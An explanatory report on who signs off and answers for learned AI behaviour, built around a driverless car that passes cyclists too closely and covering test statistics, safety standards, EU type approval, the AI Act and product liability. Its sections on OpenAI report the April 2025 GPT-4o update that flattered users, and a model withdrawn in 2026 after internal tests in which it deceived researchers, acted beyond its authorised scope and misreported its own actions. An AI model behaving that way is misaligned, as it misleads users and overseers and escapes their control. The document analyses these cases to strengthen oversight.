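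This approach fits some labels better than others. If a labeller marks a bicycle as a motorcycle, a second person can look at the picture and correct the mistake. A close pass has no correct score in the same sense, and two careful raters may disagree. A developer can still check scores against the new requirement by measuring the clearance in each rated path and seeing how the scores vary with it. If many paths with less than a metre of clearance scored 8 or more, the ratings conflict with the requirement, even if every rater followed the guideline exactly.

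The European Commission requires manufacturers to show that their simulators agree with physical tests, and does not accept simulation in place of the physical tests on its list. Those tests include a dummy cyclist crossing the lane at 15 km/h, one riding ahead in the same direction, and one going straight on while the car turns right across its path. Their stated purpose is to show that the car avoids a collision. A car that misses the dummy by 20 centimetres has still avoided a collision, so a developer should also record the clearance in the same runs.

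### Why an average can hide the dangerous scene

A blocking threshold is a result that stops the release, however well the system does otherwise. The developer has to set this threshold before the test, for the same reason that the developer should not base the required distance on the car's own results. The developer also has to choose the right quantity to measure, and the average rating is a poor choice.

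Suppose a car drives through ten test scenes and scores 9 in nine of them and 4 in the one with a cyclist. Its average is

(9 × 9 + 4) / 10 = 8.5

On Waymo's scale, a path needs a score of about 6 to count as safe and feasible. A car could average 8.5, higher than the 7.986 that won Waymo's 2025 competition, and still score below 6 in some scenes. A developer choosing by the average would release that car over one that scores 8 in every scene. A rule that no scene may score below 6 would block the first car and pass the second.

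The Rater Feedback Score's floor of 4 makes the dangerous scene even harder to see in the average. If the tenth path deserved a 0, the true average would be 8.1, but the reported one would still be 8.5. A score of 4 also does not always mean danger. Xu and colleagues show a car that turned right when every rated path turned left, and it got a 4 because it was far from all of them. A car that waited behind a bicycle could also get a 4 if raters had scored only paths that overtook. So a low score should stop the release until someone has looked at the scene, and the measured clearance should have its own threshold.

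The EU rules also require more than a good average. A manufacturer has to show that its car does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so a good record on motorways cannot make up for a bad one with cyclists.

### How many clean tests are enough

A developer may also want to limit how often the car breaks the requirement. Suppose the car makes n passes in testing and never comes closer than 1.5 metres. If the true chance of a close pass is p, and the passes are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

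(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. If a test fails, the developer can still show that the rate is below the target, but needs more tests to do so.

| Close passes seen | Upper bound on the rate | Tests needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
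|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | about 77,500 |

The developer has to choose the row in advance. If it keeps testing after each failure until the numbers look acceptable, the 95% no longer holds.

The rule also assumes that the test passes resemble the ones the car will make in service. Thirty thousand simulated passes on one straight road, with small changes in the cyclist's speed, are closer to one test repeated many times than to 30,000 independent ones. They provide little evidence of how the car will behave at a roundabout in the rain. The rule further assumes that the measurements catch every failure and that the software stays the same, so an update that changes how the car drives needs new evidence.

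Choosing among several systems also weakens the result. A car whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 passes without a failure. If a developer trains and tests fourteen such cars, there is a 51% chance that at least one will do so. The same problem arises when the team retrains a car that failed and gives it the same test again. Keeping some test scenes away from the training team until the final run helps in both cases.

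Public rating data is far too small to support such a claim. Even if a model drove safely through all 1,505 scenes that Waymo reserves for testing, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/1,505, or about 1 in 500, and would apply only to rare situations like those in the dataset. The target also needs thought, because at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a fleet that passes 50,000 cyclists a day would still make five close passes a day.

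### Recording dissent and naming who accepts the risk

Whoever signs has to decide whether that remaining rate is acceptable, and some of the people who worked on the car may think it isn't. The record should include their objections, the evidence they gave, what the company did about each objection and who overruled it. In safety cases, such an objection is called a defeater because it could defeat one of the argument's claims. A test driver's note that the car "feels too close" to bicycles is a defeater even before anyone has measured the gap, and someone should measure it before the release.

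ISO 26262 protects dissent partly by separating roles. For the most dangerous class of hazard, the assessor must be independent, in management, resources and release authority, from the department that built the system. The assessor recommends accepting the system, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it. The person responsible then puts their name and signature on the release document. These provisions cover malfunctions, so a developer has to choose to apply them to the learned behaviour as well. ISO 21448 calls for a comparable evaluation before release, which can go into the same document.

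For the cyclist, the signed statement might record that the car never broke the 1.5-metre requirement in 30,000 varied test passes, but that the failure rate in service could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. It might also record that one tester objected to the car's behaviour near parked cars, and that the named person accepts all this for roads with limits up to 50 km/h. That person needs the power to refuse to sign. Otherwise they become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), calls a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for a system they had little control over.

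UL 4600 sets few tests of its own. It lists topics that a safety case has to address, and an independent assessor checks the case. It also adds a way to reopen the decision through safety performance indicators, which are measurements that the developer compares with a threshold to see whether a claim in the safety case still holds. A claim of at most 1 close pass in 10,000 encounters with a bicycle has failed if road logs show 1 in 2,000, and whoever signed then has to decide whether the car stays in service.

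### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release decision in which most of these steps went wrong. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI does not report retraining the model without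 the clicks, so exactly how much they contributed is unknown.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the company's release process had no test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Results from general behaviour tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

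Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Nobody had asked the staff testing this update to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but a few said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive test results. It launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

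Those positive signals were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI judges its user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. A model trained to earn users' approval was likely to earn it in a trial, whether or not its answers were good for them. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they were independent of that feedback.

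The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch. Problems with deception, reliability or personality would be grounds to block a release, even when the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. These are sensible responses to the lack of a test, the lack of a threshold and the overruling of dissent.

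OpenAI names no one in its account. It writes throughout that "we" made the decision, and accepts responsibility as a company. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) asked who had been accountable for authorising the release, how the approval process worked and what result the update had needed to reach. It also pointed out that outsiders could not verify OpenAI's corrections, since the company had published only high-level summaries of them. A signed record would be an obvious document for lawyers to request in the later lawsuits over ChatGPT.

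### The release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026

Seventeen months later OpenAI did stop a release because of a model's behaviour. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It had planned to launch the model in October. Gangwar reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at tasks done without human help, but that in internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had set.

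The decision rested on specific tests. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, writes that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, named two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions. These poor results outweighed a gain in ability, as they should under a blocking threshold, whereas in 2025 good results elsewhere had outweighed doubts about behaviour.

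But a good threshold needs more than a comparison with the previous model, which would catch a decline but let through a new model that was exactly as bad as the old one. A car developer that checked only whether the new version passed cyclists more closely than the last would never correct both versions' habit of passing too closely. OpenAI could apply these tests because it already knew which behaviours to look for. Catching a habit that nobody has thought of, like its chatbots' frequent mentions of goblins, still depends on testers noticing something odd and managers listening to them.

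### What type approval adds

OpenAI decided both times by its own rules. Before selling a vehicle type in Europe, a carmaker also needs type approval, an authority's certification that the type meets the rules. The EU's 2022 regulation, in force with its March 2026 amendment, covers driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area, vehicles that run on fixed routes, and automated parking. Under the small-series scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. The Commission has begun to lift that limit, first for automated parking.

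The manufacturer has to state that its driving system is free from unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines by comparison with manually driven vehicles in similar service. It supports the statement with a hazard analysis, acceptance criteria and test results. It must also show how it arrived at the system's "logic" during development. For a car trained on ratings, that should arguably include the rating guideline and the training settings, although the regulation was not written with ratings in mind. The authority and the manufacturer keep the documents for at least ten years after production ends, so the records should still exist if a cyclist is injured late in the car's life.

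The European Commission suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible acceptance criterion, though the figure is only indicative and manufacturers may use other measures. By the rule of three, proving this rate directly would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than two years of continuous driving by 1,500 cars. A manufacturer cannot do that before launch, so it has to rely on simulation and on more frequent events, such as near misses. A count of deaths would also leave out nearly all close passes.

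The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes and training it uses to manage safety from design until the car leaves service. The certificate lasts up to three years. The system must cover requirements, testing, the tracking and repair of failures, and release. It must also include monitoring of cars on the road and regular internal audits by people independent of the work. Since the 2026 amendment, the manufacturer must ensure these requirements extend to "any organization involved in the development" of the driving system, including contractors. On a natural reading, that includes a labelling firm whose ratings train the car, though the wording leaves unclear how much such a firm must do.

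The sign-off stays with the company even after the state grants approval. The authority's assessors, who must be competent in ISO 26262 and the earlier version of ISO 21448, spot-check whether the safety argument is understandable and logical and whether the testing supports it. They also run or witness physical tests. They do not retrain the model or rate its driving, and they may not notice a habit that the manufacturer's tests missed.

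### The new UN rules

In June, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving (UN News, 2026). They come as two texts with largely the same technical content but different legal force. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries including the United States and China can choose to put into their own law.

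UN Regulation No. 185, the binding text, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the countries in the agreement have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. According to the drafts' summary, the EU was expected to add it to its own approval rules soon after adoption.

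The new rules centre on a safety case, in which a manufacturer must present claims, arguments and evidence that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, show that its test environments are credible, monitor its cars in service and report significant safety events. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation.

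Comparing the car with a careful driver rather than an ordinary one could matter a good deal to the cyclist. Many human drivers pass bicycles too closely. A car that learned from recordings of them might do no worse than average, but it would still fall short of a careful driver who leaves the legal distance. Manufacturers will have some freedom, though, to say what a careful driver does. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the official guidance, asks them to explain how they apply the concept and does not presume that any one approach is better. An authority that wants the passing distance stated in metres will probably have to ask for it.

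### Whether the person who signs is personally answerable

The EU rules require a person to sign, but the signature mainly binds the company. When a manufacturer applies for its safety management certificate, it declares that the necessary processes are in place. The declaration gives the name and function of the person who signs as the manufacturer's representative. If the processes are seriously deficient, the authority can withdraw the certificate. The EU's general type-approval law also provides for fines on companies of up to €30,000 per vehicle. The AI Act's declaration of conformity similarly names a person who signs for the company.

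The United States does not require automated driving systems to be approved before sale and has no federal safety standard for them. State boards can discipline a licensed engineer who approves unsafe work, but most states do not require engineers who work for manufacturers to have a licence. The national body that sets the licensing exams stopped offering one in software engineering in 2019, after very few people had taken it. The person who signs off a driving model will therefore rarely have a licence that a board could revoke.

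Individuals can, however, be punished for deliberate dishonesty. A US court sentenced the Volkswagen engineer James Liang to 40 months in prison in 2017 for helping to deceive regulators about diesel emissions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which introduces the authorised self-driving entity, makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold safety information, and individual managers can be liable as well as the company. Individuals can also be liable under ordinary criminal law and negligence, but this depends on what they knew and did, and a signature is only evidence of that.

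No general rule in the EU or the United States makes someone personally liable merely for honestly signing off a learned behaviour that later did harm. Lawmakers could create one. US company law already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, and those who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison. Supporters of a similar duty for AI could argue that it would give whoever signs a strong reason to refuse a doubtful release. The main objection is that nobody can inspect a trained model as an accountant inspects a ledger, so careful people might refuse to sign and companies might turn to someone less careful.

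Liability for knowingly false statements answers most of that objection. The signatory could not promise that the car will never pass too closely, but could be held liable for lying about how the company tested it, how often it failed and who objected.

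## What the EU AI Act requires developers to record about ratings

Whoever signs off the car needs a record to rely on. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains the most detailed legal list of what an AI developer, which it calls a "provider", must record. Most of the list does not apply to cars, though it does apply to other systems that learn from ratings, including the models behind chatbots. EU lawmakers intend to carry part of it into vehicle law, and a carmaker can use it voluntarily as an outline for documenting how its car learned to pass cyclists.

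### Why the car is high-risk but mostly exempt

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Software that steers a car fits that description, but which requirements apply depends on the product's section of Annex I. Products in Section A, such as medical devices, have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Section B covers industries with their own approval systems, including cars and aircraft, and Article 2(2) applies very little of the Act to them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" that amended the Act in July, limits the parts that apply to the definition in Article 6(1), a new provision on real-world testing and the Act's closing articles.

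Some of those closing articles in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) amended the EU's regulations on type approval and vehicle safety. When the European Commission writes certain detailed rules under those regulations for AI safety components, it must now take into account Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which include the requirements on training data and technical documentation. The Commission's rules for driverless vehicles are of this kind, but their latest amendment dates from March 2026, before the duty began on 27 July. According to the omnibus's preamble, vehicle law and the other Section B laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", but the preamble sets no date.

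The arrangement for cars is weaker than the one for machinery. The omnibus moved machinery into Section B as well, but it ordered the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements, including quality management and incident reporting, that apply by 2 August 2028. For cars, the Commission only has to take the requirements on data and documentation into account. Type approval already covers safety management, record-keeping and a signature, so the main gap is in the training data. A carmaker may have to explain its system's "logic" to an authority without being asked who rated the driving or what guideline the raters followed.

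### Dates and missing standards

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | Duty to take the Act's requirements into account in new vehicle rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the general-purpose rules against new models |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement against general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
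| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Section A products (originally 2 August 2027) |

As of December 2026, no developer yet has to keep the records that the Act requires for high-risk systems. A system that reaches the market before the requirements apply to it stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. This could matter a good deal for systems that learn from ratings, because developers retrain them often. It is unclear whether retraining on a new batch of ratings, with the same software and guideline, would count as a significant change in design.

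Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, describes prEN 18286, a draft standard on quality management that appeared on 30 October 2025. Nine months later, the omnibus still cited the "delayed preparation of standards". Until there is a standard for training data, each developer must decide how much detail about its ratings is enough.

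### What Articles 10 and 11 require

The Act doesn't mention raters, reward models or rating guidelines, but Article 10 covers much of what a developer does with them. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's online text as amended, requires suitable practices for managing training, validation and testing data. These practices must address design choices, the origin of the data, and its preparation, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". Aggregation here probably means combining data in general, which would include counting three raters' votes on a close pass.

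Ratings are very likely training data under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, which defines the term as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A developer that turned its ratings into a formula, as Waymo did with the Rater Feedback Score, would have a weak argument that the formula is not data, because the formula cannot score anything without the raters' points.

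Perhaps the most useful item in Article 10 concerns assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The car's developer would have to state its assumption that a high score means a safe pass, and anyone who reads it could then ask whether raters can judge distance on a flat screen. The developer must also look for biases that could affect health and safety, such as a pool of raters who all drive and never cycle. It must consider where the car will operate, because ratings from people used to American roads may be a poor guide to driving in a German town.

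Article 11 turns these practices into a document. Under Springlex's *Article 11 Technical documentation* (2024), an online copy of the provision, the provider has to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The required contents are in Annex IV, and five of them bear closely on ratings, as the European Commission's *Annex IV* shows:

- the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the system is designed to optimise for
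- how the provider obtained and selected the data, and its labelling procedures
- the tests, with logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk to health and safety
- why the performance measures are appropriate for this particular system

The last item would require a developer to justify using an average rating as a test of safety. But the wording is often loose. Annex IV requires only "a general description" of the training data sets, and it requires labelling procedures only "where relevant", with supervised learning given as an example. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to produce.

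### Responsibility inside and outside the company

Article 17 comes closest to requiring the provider to say who is responsible. The provider must run a quality management system with written procedures for data labelling, aggregation and retention, among other things. The European Commission's *Article 17* also requires "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for every part of that system, so someone has to be responsible for labelling. The German engineering association VDE says that, under the draft standard, the company's strategy should assign responsibility to top management.

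These responsibilities cover procedures, though, rather than what the system learns. A company could make one manager responsible for recruiting raters, another for the guideline and a third for training, and still have nobody responsible for how much room the car gives a cyclist. A developer can avoid this by naming an owner for each important behaviour, but Article 17 does not clearly require it.

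*Article 18*, as published online by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. The list does not include individual ratings. The provider must have a procedure for retaining data, but it chooses how long to keep the data. Article 74 lets authorities inspect training data, which helps only if the provider still has it. A developer could therefore keep an excellent description of its ratings for ten years but delete the ratings themselves, leaving no way to trace the close pass to a particular group of raters.

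If an outside firm supplied the ratings, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The text in the European Commission's *Article 25* covers third parties that supply "tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in a high-risk system. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, interprets the requirement in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) as a general responsibility for any third party supplying these inputs. Labelling is clearly a service, but a labelling firm could argue that its service was used to build the system and is not used "in" it.

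In practice the agreement should entitle the developer to the firm's records of its raters and their individual answers. The omnibus added fines for breaches of Article 25(4), but only for "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator includes manufacturers, importers and distributors, among others, but not a company that only sells ratings. So without an agreement, the developer risks a fine, but the labelling firm probably does not.

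A customer can also become the provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system. Retraining it on clicks from the customer's own users might count as such a modification. The original developer would then have to cooperate with the new provider. Since the omnibus, this cooperation explicitly includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes.

Finally, Article 47 requires the provider to sign a declaration that the system complies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the required contents, *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity*, includes a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility". The developer therefore cannot answer an authority by blaming the labelling firm. The phrase applies to the declaration and does not settle who pays for an injury. The Act gives an injured cyclist no claim to compensation, and the Commission has withdrawn its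 proposed AI Liability Directive. However, a breach of safety rules can help a claimant under product liability law.

### General-purpose models

Article 53 already requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep records. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must document the model and its development and give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) again requires the documentation to include the key design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is designed to optimise for. Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office can enforce the rules against new models from August 2026, one year after the rules began to apply.

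Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive evidence. Those who sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) agree to keep the documentation, including earlier versions, for ten years after the model goes on the market.

The code comes with a *Model Documentation Form*. Its "Decision rationale" field requires a description of "how and why key design choices were made in model training", with a recommended length of 200 words. Another field, of about 300 words, covers how the developer obtained and selected its data, including the methods and resources used for annotation. These answers are short, given that a developer may have collected ratings from many groups of people under several guidelines.

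Both fields go to the AI Office and national authorities on request, but not to companies that build products on the model. A carmaker that started from a general model for images and text, as the Poutine team did, would not automatically learn why that model's developer had chosen its raters or reward. It could ask for more information if it needed it to understand the model's limitations or comply with the Act, and signatories normally have to reply within 14 days. A company that modifies a general-purpose model enough to become its provider has to document only the modification, so if it added a stage of training on ratings, it would mostly have to explain the ratings.

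### Is "raters preferred it" a rationale?

Suppose an authority asks a developer why its car passes cyclists at 70 centimetres, and the developer replies that raters preferred paths like that. This may be true, but the developer designed the process that produced the result. On one reading of the Act, the guideline, the weights and the aggregation rule are therefore key design choices, and each needs a rationale.

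The text supports this reading quite well. Article 10 requires the developer to manage design choices, labelling, aggregation and assumptions. Annex IV requires the developer to explain what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters", and it's hard to explain a reward without the points and weights behind it. Under Article 11, the documentation is meant to let authorities assess whether the system complies, which they could not do if they learned only that raters liked the close pass.

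On the other reading, the Act leaves the question open because it doesn't define a "key" design choice. A company could say that the decision to train on human ratings was the key choice, that better driving was the rationale, and that the point values were details. The *Model Documentation Form* gives this some support. In its example of a training description, a model is "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (ten passes through the data) to align it with human values and make it more useful. The example omits who the humans were, what they were told to prefer and how their answers were combined.

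That example is weaker support than it looks, because it belongs to the field that describes the training process. The developer must explain "why" in a separate field for the rationale. The form is also for general-purpose models and is not an interpretation of Annex IV.

The Act is better read as requiring reasons for the guideline, weights and aggregation rule when those settings could change whether the system is safe. Preference can be a sufficient reason where the aim is to please people, as with the tone of a chatbot's answers. In the cyclist's case the aim is to avoid injury, and a rater's preference is only evidence of how to do that. But the Act does not clearly say how detailed the reasons must be, and an undemanding authority might accept two general sentences about the guideline. The guidelines that the Commission must publish on applying Articles 8 to 15 would be an obvious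 place to settle this.

Even if a developer successfully argued that nobody decided the distance, it would still have to discuss the close pass elsewhere in its documentation. Annex IV also covers foreseeable unintended outcomes that endanger health and safety, and the close pass is foreseeable.

### A specimen record for the close pass

The invented record below is for a driverless taxi in German towns and follows Annex IV's headings. A carmaker could keep a record like this now, although the Act does not require it.

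| Annex IV heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and version | Driverless taxi, version 4.2, for roads with limits up to 50 km/h. |
| Design choice: rating guideline | Version 7 deducts 5 points for passing within 1.5 metres of a cyclist, so such a path scores at most 5 and fails our minimum of 6. Version 6 deducted 2, which let a near miss tie with a hesitant wide pass. The head of driving policy approved the change. |
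| Design choice: aggregation | Three raters judge each path. We reject it if two of them find it unacceptable overall. Averaging their scores had let some of these paths through. |
| What the system optimises for | Average reward minus 0.4 times the divergence from the model trained on human driving. At 1, the car kept too many of the close passes it had learned from people. At 0.1, it began to brake for bicycles chained to railings. |
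| Assumptions | We assumed that raters could judge clearance from video. In a check against measured distances they overestimated narrow gaps, so the rating tool now displays the clearance in metres. |
| Data and labelling | 60 raters from one labelling firm, 25 of whom cycle every week. We hold each rater's separate answers and every version of the guideline. |
| Tests | 30,000 varied passes, none closer than 1.5 metres. The 95% upper bound is 1 close pass in 10,000. The head of testing signed and dated the report. |
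| Foreseeable unintended outcomes | The car may pass too closely where parked cars narrow the road. A test driver objected to its behaviour there. We added 4,000 of these scenes to the test, and the driver still disagrees with the release. |
| Suitability of the measures | The average rating does not measure distance, so clearance has its own threshold and can block the release. |

Each entry in the table gives the alternative that the developer rejected and what happened when the developer tried it. A less careful developer could replace the second, third and fourth entries with "we trained the system on expert ratings to improve safety and comfort", which leaves out both. An investigator could use the fuller entries to see what the company knew before the accident and whether the person who approved the guideline had a good reason for it.

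Parts of the record go further than Annex IV clearly requires. The Act has no heading for dissent, and it requires dated signatures on test reports but not on the choice of a guideline. It also does not clearly require developers to record the results at rejected settings. A candid entry about the test driver's objection might help a claimant, but leaving the objection out would be riskier if the driver later gave evidence.

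### Reward Reports

Before the Act became law, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) proposed documenting what a system is trained to pursue in reinforcement learning, where it tries actions and learns from rewards. Their white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, argued that the risks begin with how designers specify the task, so checking the finished system's behaviour is not enough. Its definition of a reward includes rewards that come from a learned model, so it would cover a reward model.

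A Reward Report records which kinds of feedback the designers included, which measures of performance they considered and why they thought the chosen reward was appropriate. It also sets out when they will revise the report after seeing how the system performs. For the taxi, it might commit the developer to reviewing the rating guideline if road logs show more than 1 close pass in 10,000. Gilbert and colleagues call these reports "living documents" and recommend them for external oversight of systems in safety-critical areas.

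The proposal overlaps with Annex IV but has a wider audience. The Act's technical documentation goes mainly to authorities and the bodies that assess compliance. Gilbert and colleagues wanted trade regulators, standards bodies and civil society organisations to use the reports, and outsiders to be able to audit design choices and challenge them in court. They also hoped that designers of such systems would become more like civil engineers, with credentials that public authorities certify.

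Little of this has become law. The Act does not require a Reward Report by that name, and its similar wording on what a system is "designed to optimise for" was in the Commission's April 2021 draft, before the white paper appeared. Gilbert and several of the same colleagues later published sample reports, including one for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, but developers have not made such reports a standard part of a release. OpenAI's account of its chatbots' habit of mentioning goblins contains some of what a Reward Report would have recorded about the "Nerdy" personality's reward, but the company wrote it after the habit had spread.

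## Claiming compensation for a defective product in the EU

If the car injures a cyclist, the developer's records become evidence. The cyclist's simplest claim in the EU is usually for strict liability, because the cyclist does not have to prove carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules on such claims. It requires member states to change their own laws, so a cyclist injured in Germany would sue under a German act. Those laws may be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows this.

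### Which cars the new rules cover

The new rules cover products that enter the EU market, or commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. The directive's original wording was "after 9 December", but the 1985 rules cover only products supplied before 9 December, so neither set of rules would have covered a product supplied on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in the EU's Official Journal on 7 May 2026, changed the date to 8 December.

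Which rules apply normally depends on when the individual car first reached the EU market. If a car sold in November 2026 injures a cyclist in 2030, the old 1985 directive applies. Like the new rules, it imposes strict liability and judges a product by the safety people are entitled to expect. But it gives the cyclist no right to see the developer's evidence and doesn't tell courts when to presume a defect. It also lets a developer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, even if the developer's own software update caused it.

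Germany changed its law in time. The government's February bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), proposed the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), parliament passed the new act on 8 October and the federal gazette published it on 27 October. DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, had objected that the bill changed the burden of proof more broadly than the directive requires. If the final act does go further, a company could argue that it conflicts with the directive.

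Austria is late in carrying out the directive. Januschewsky reports that the consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended on 12 November and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A cyclist generally can't enforce a directive against a private company when the state has failed to carry it out. But an Austrian court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording permits, and the cyclist might be able to claim from the state for any loss the delay caused.

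### Who is liable, and for what

The cyclist doesn't need to have bought the car or ridden in it, because the directive protects any natural person harmed by a defective product. Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product. Recital 13 in the preamble adds that the provider of an AI system should count as a manufacturer (European Parliament and Council, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024, pre-publication version), though recitals guide courts without binding them.

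A carmaker that trained its own driving software is therefore liable for the whole car. If it bought the software from a developer, the cyclist can sue both the carmaker for the car and the developer for the defective component. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and any authorised representative are liable as well, so the cyclist doesn't have to pursue a company in California or Shenzhen. A dealer becomes liable if the cyclist asks who supplied the car and the dealer can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month.

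Because the directive doesn't cover services as such, driverless taxis raise the question of whether a product or a service injured the cyclist. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a report by the European Law Institute, a non-profit body of legal scholars and practitioners, considers a taxi firm that buys autonomous cars, one of which injures a bystander. The car is a product for the purposes of the manufacturer's liability, but the taxi firm provides a service.

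A developer that runs its own taxis cannot avoid the directive in this way, because Article 4 also covers anyone who makes a product for their own use. The European Law Institute traces this to the 2001 *Veedfald* ruling, about a hospital authority that had made a defective fluid for its own transplant operations. The institute doubts whether the Court of Justice would extend *Veedfald* to software that is closely integrated with a service, such as a social network's moderation system. That doubt should matter less for a car, because a car is a physical product.

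The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. A cyclist could claim for a broken wrist, lost wages and a bent bicycle, unless the bicycle was used only for work. Whether the cyclist can also claim for pain and suffering depends on national law. A rider who was frightened but not injured has no claim, unless the fright led to a medically recognised psychological condition. Most close passes cause none of these kinds of harm, so the directive doesn't cover them.

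### A defect that nobody chose

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than EU or national law requires. The test concerns the product's safety, so it makes no difference whether an engineer wrote a rule for a 70-centimetre gap, raters rewarded that gap or the car learned it from human drivers.

The European Law Institute concludes that a court can ask whether the risk exists and whether people can reasonably expect it not to, without examining the code or comparing it with a hypothetical correct version. The institute cautions that software errors are common and largely unavoidable, and that an accident does not prove a defect, because the standard is not absolute safety. It also notes that lawyers dispute whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, or against the cost of making it safer. A developer would want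 to make that comparison if leaving more room when passing bicycles meant long queues behind them.

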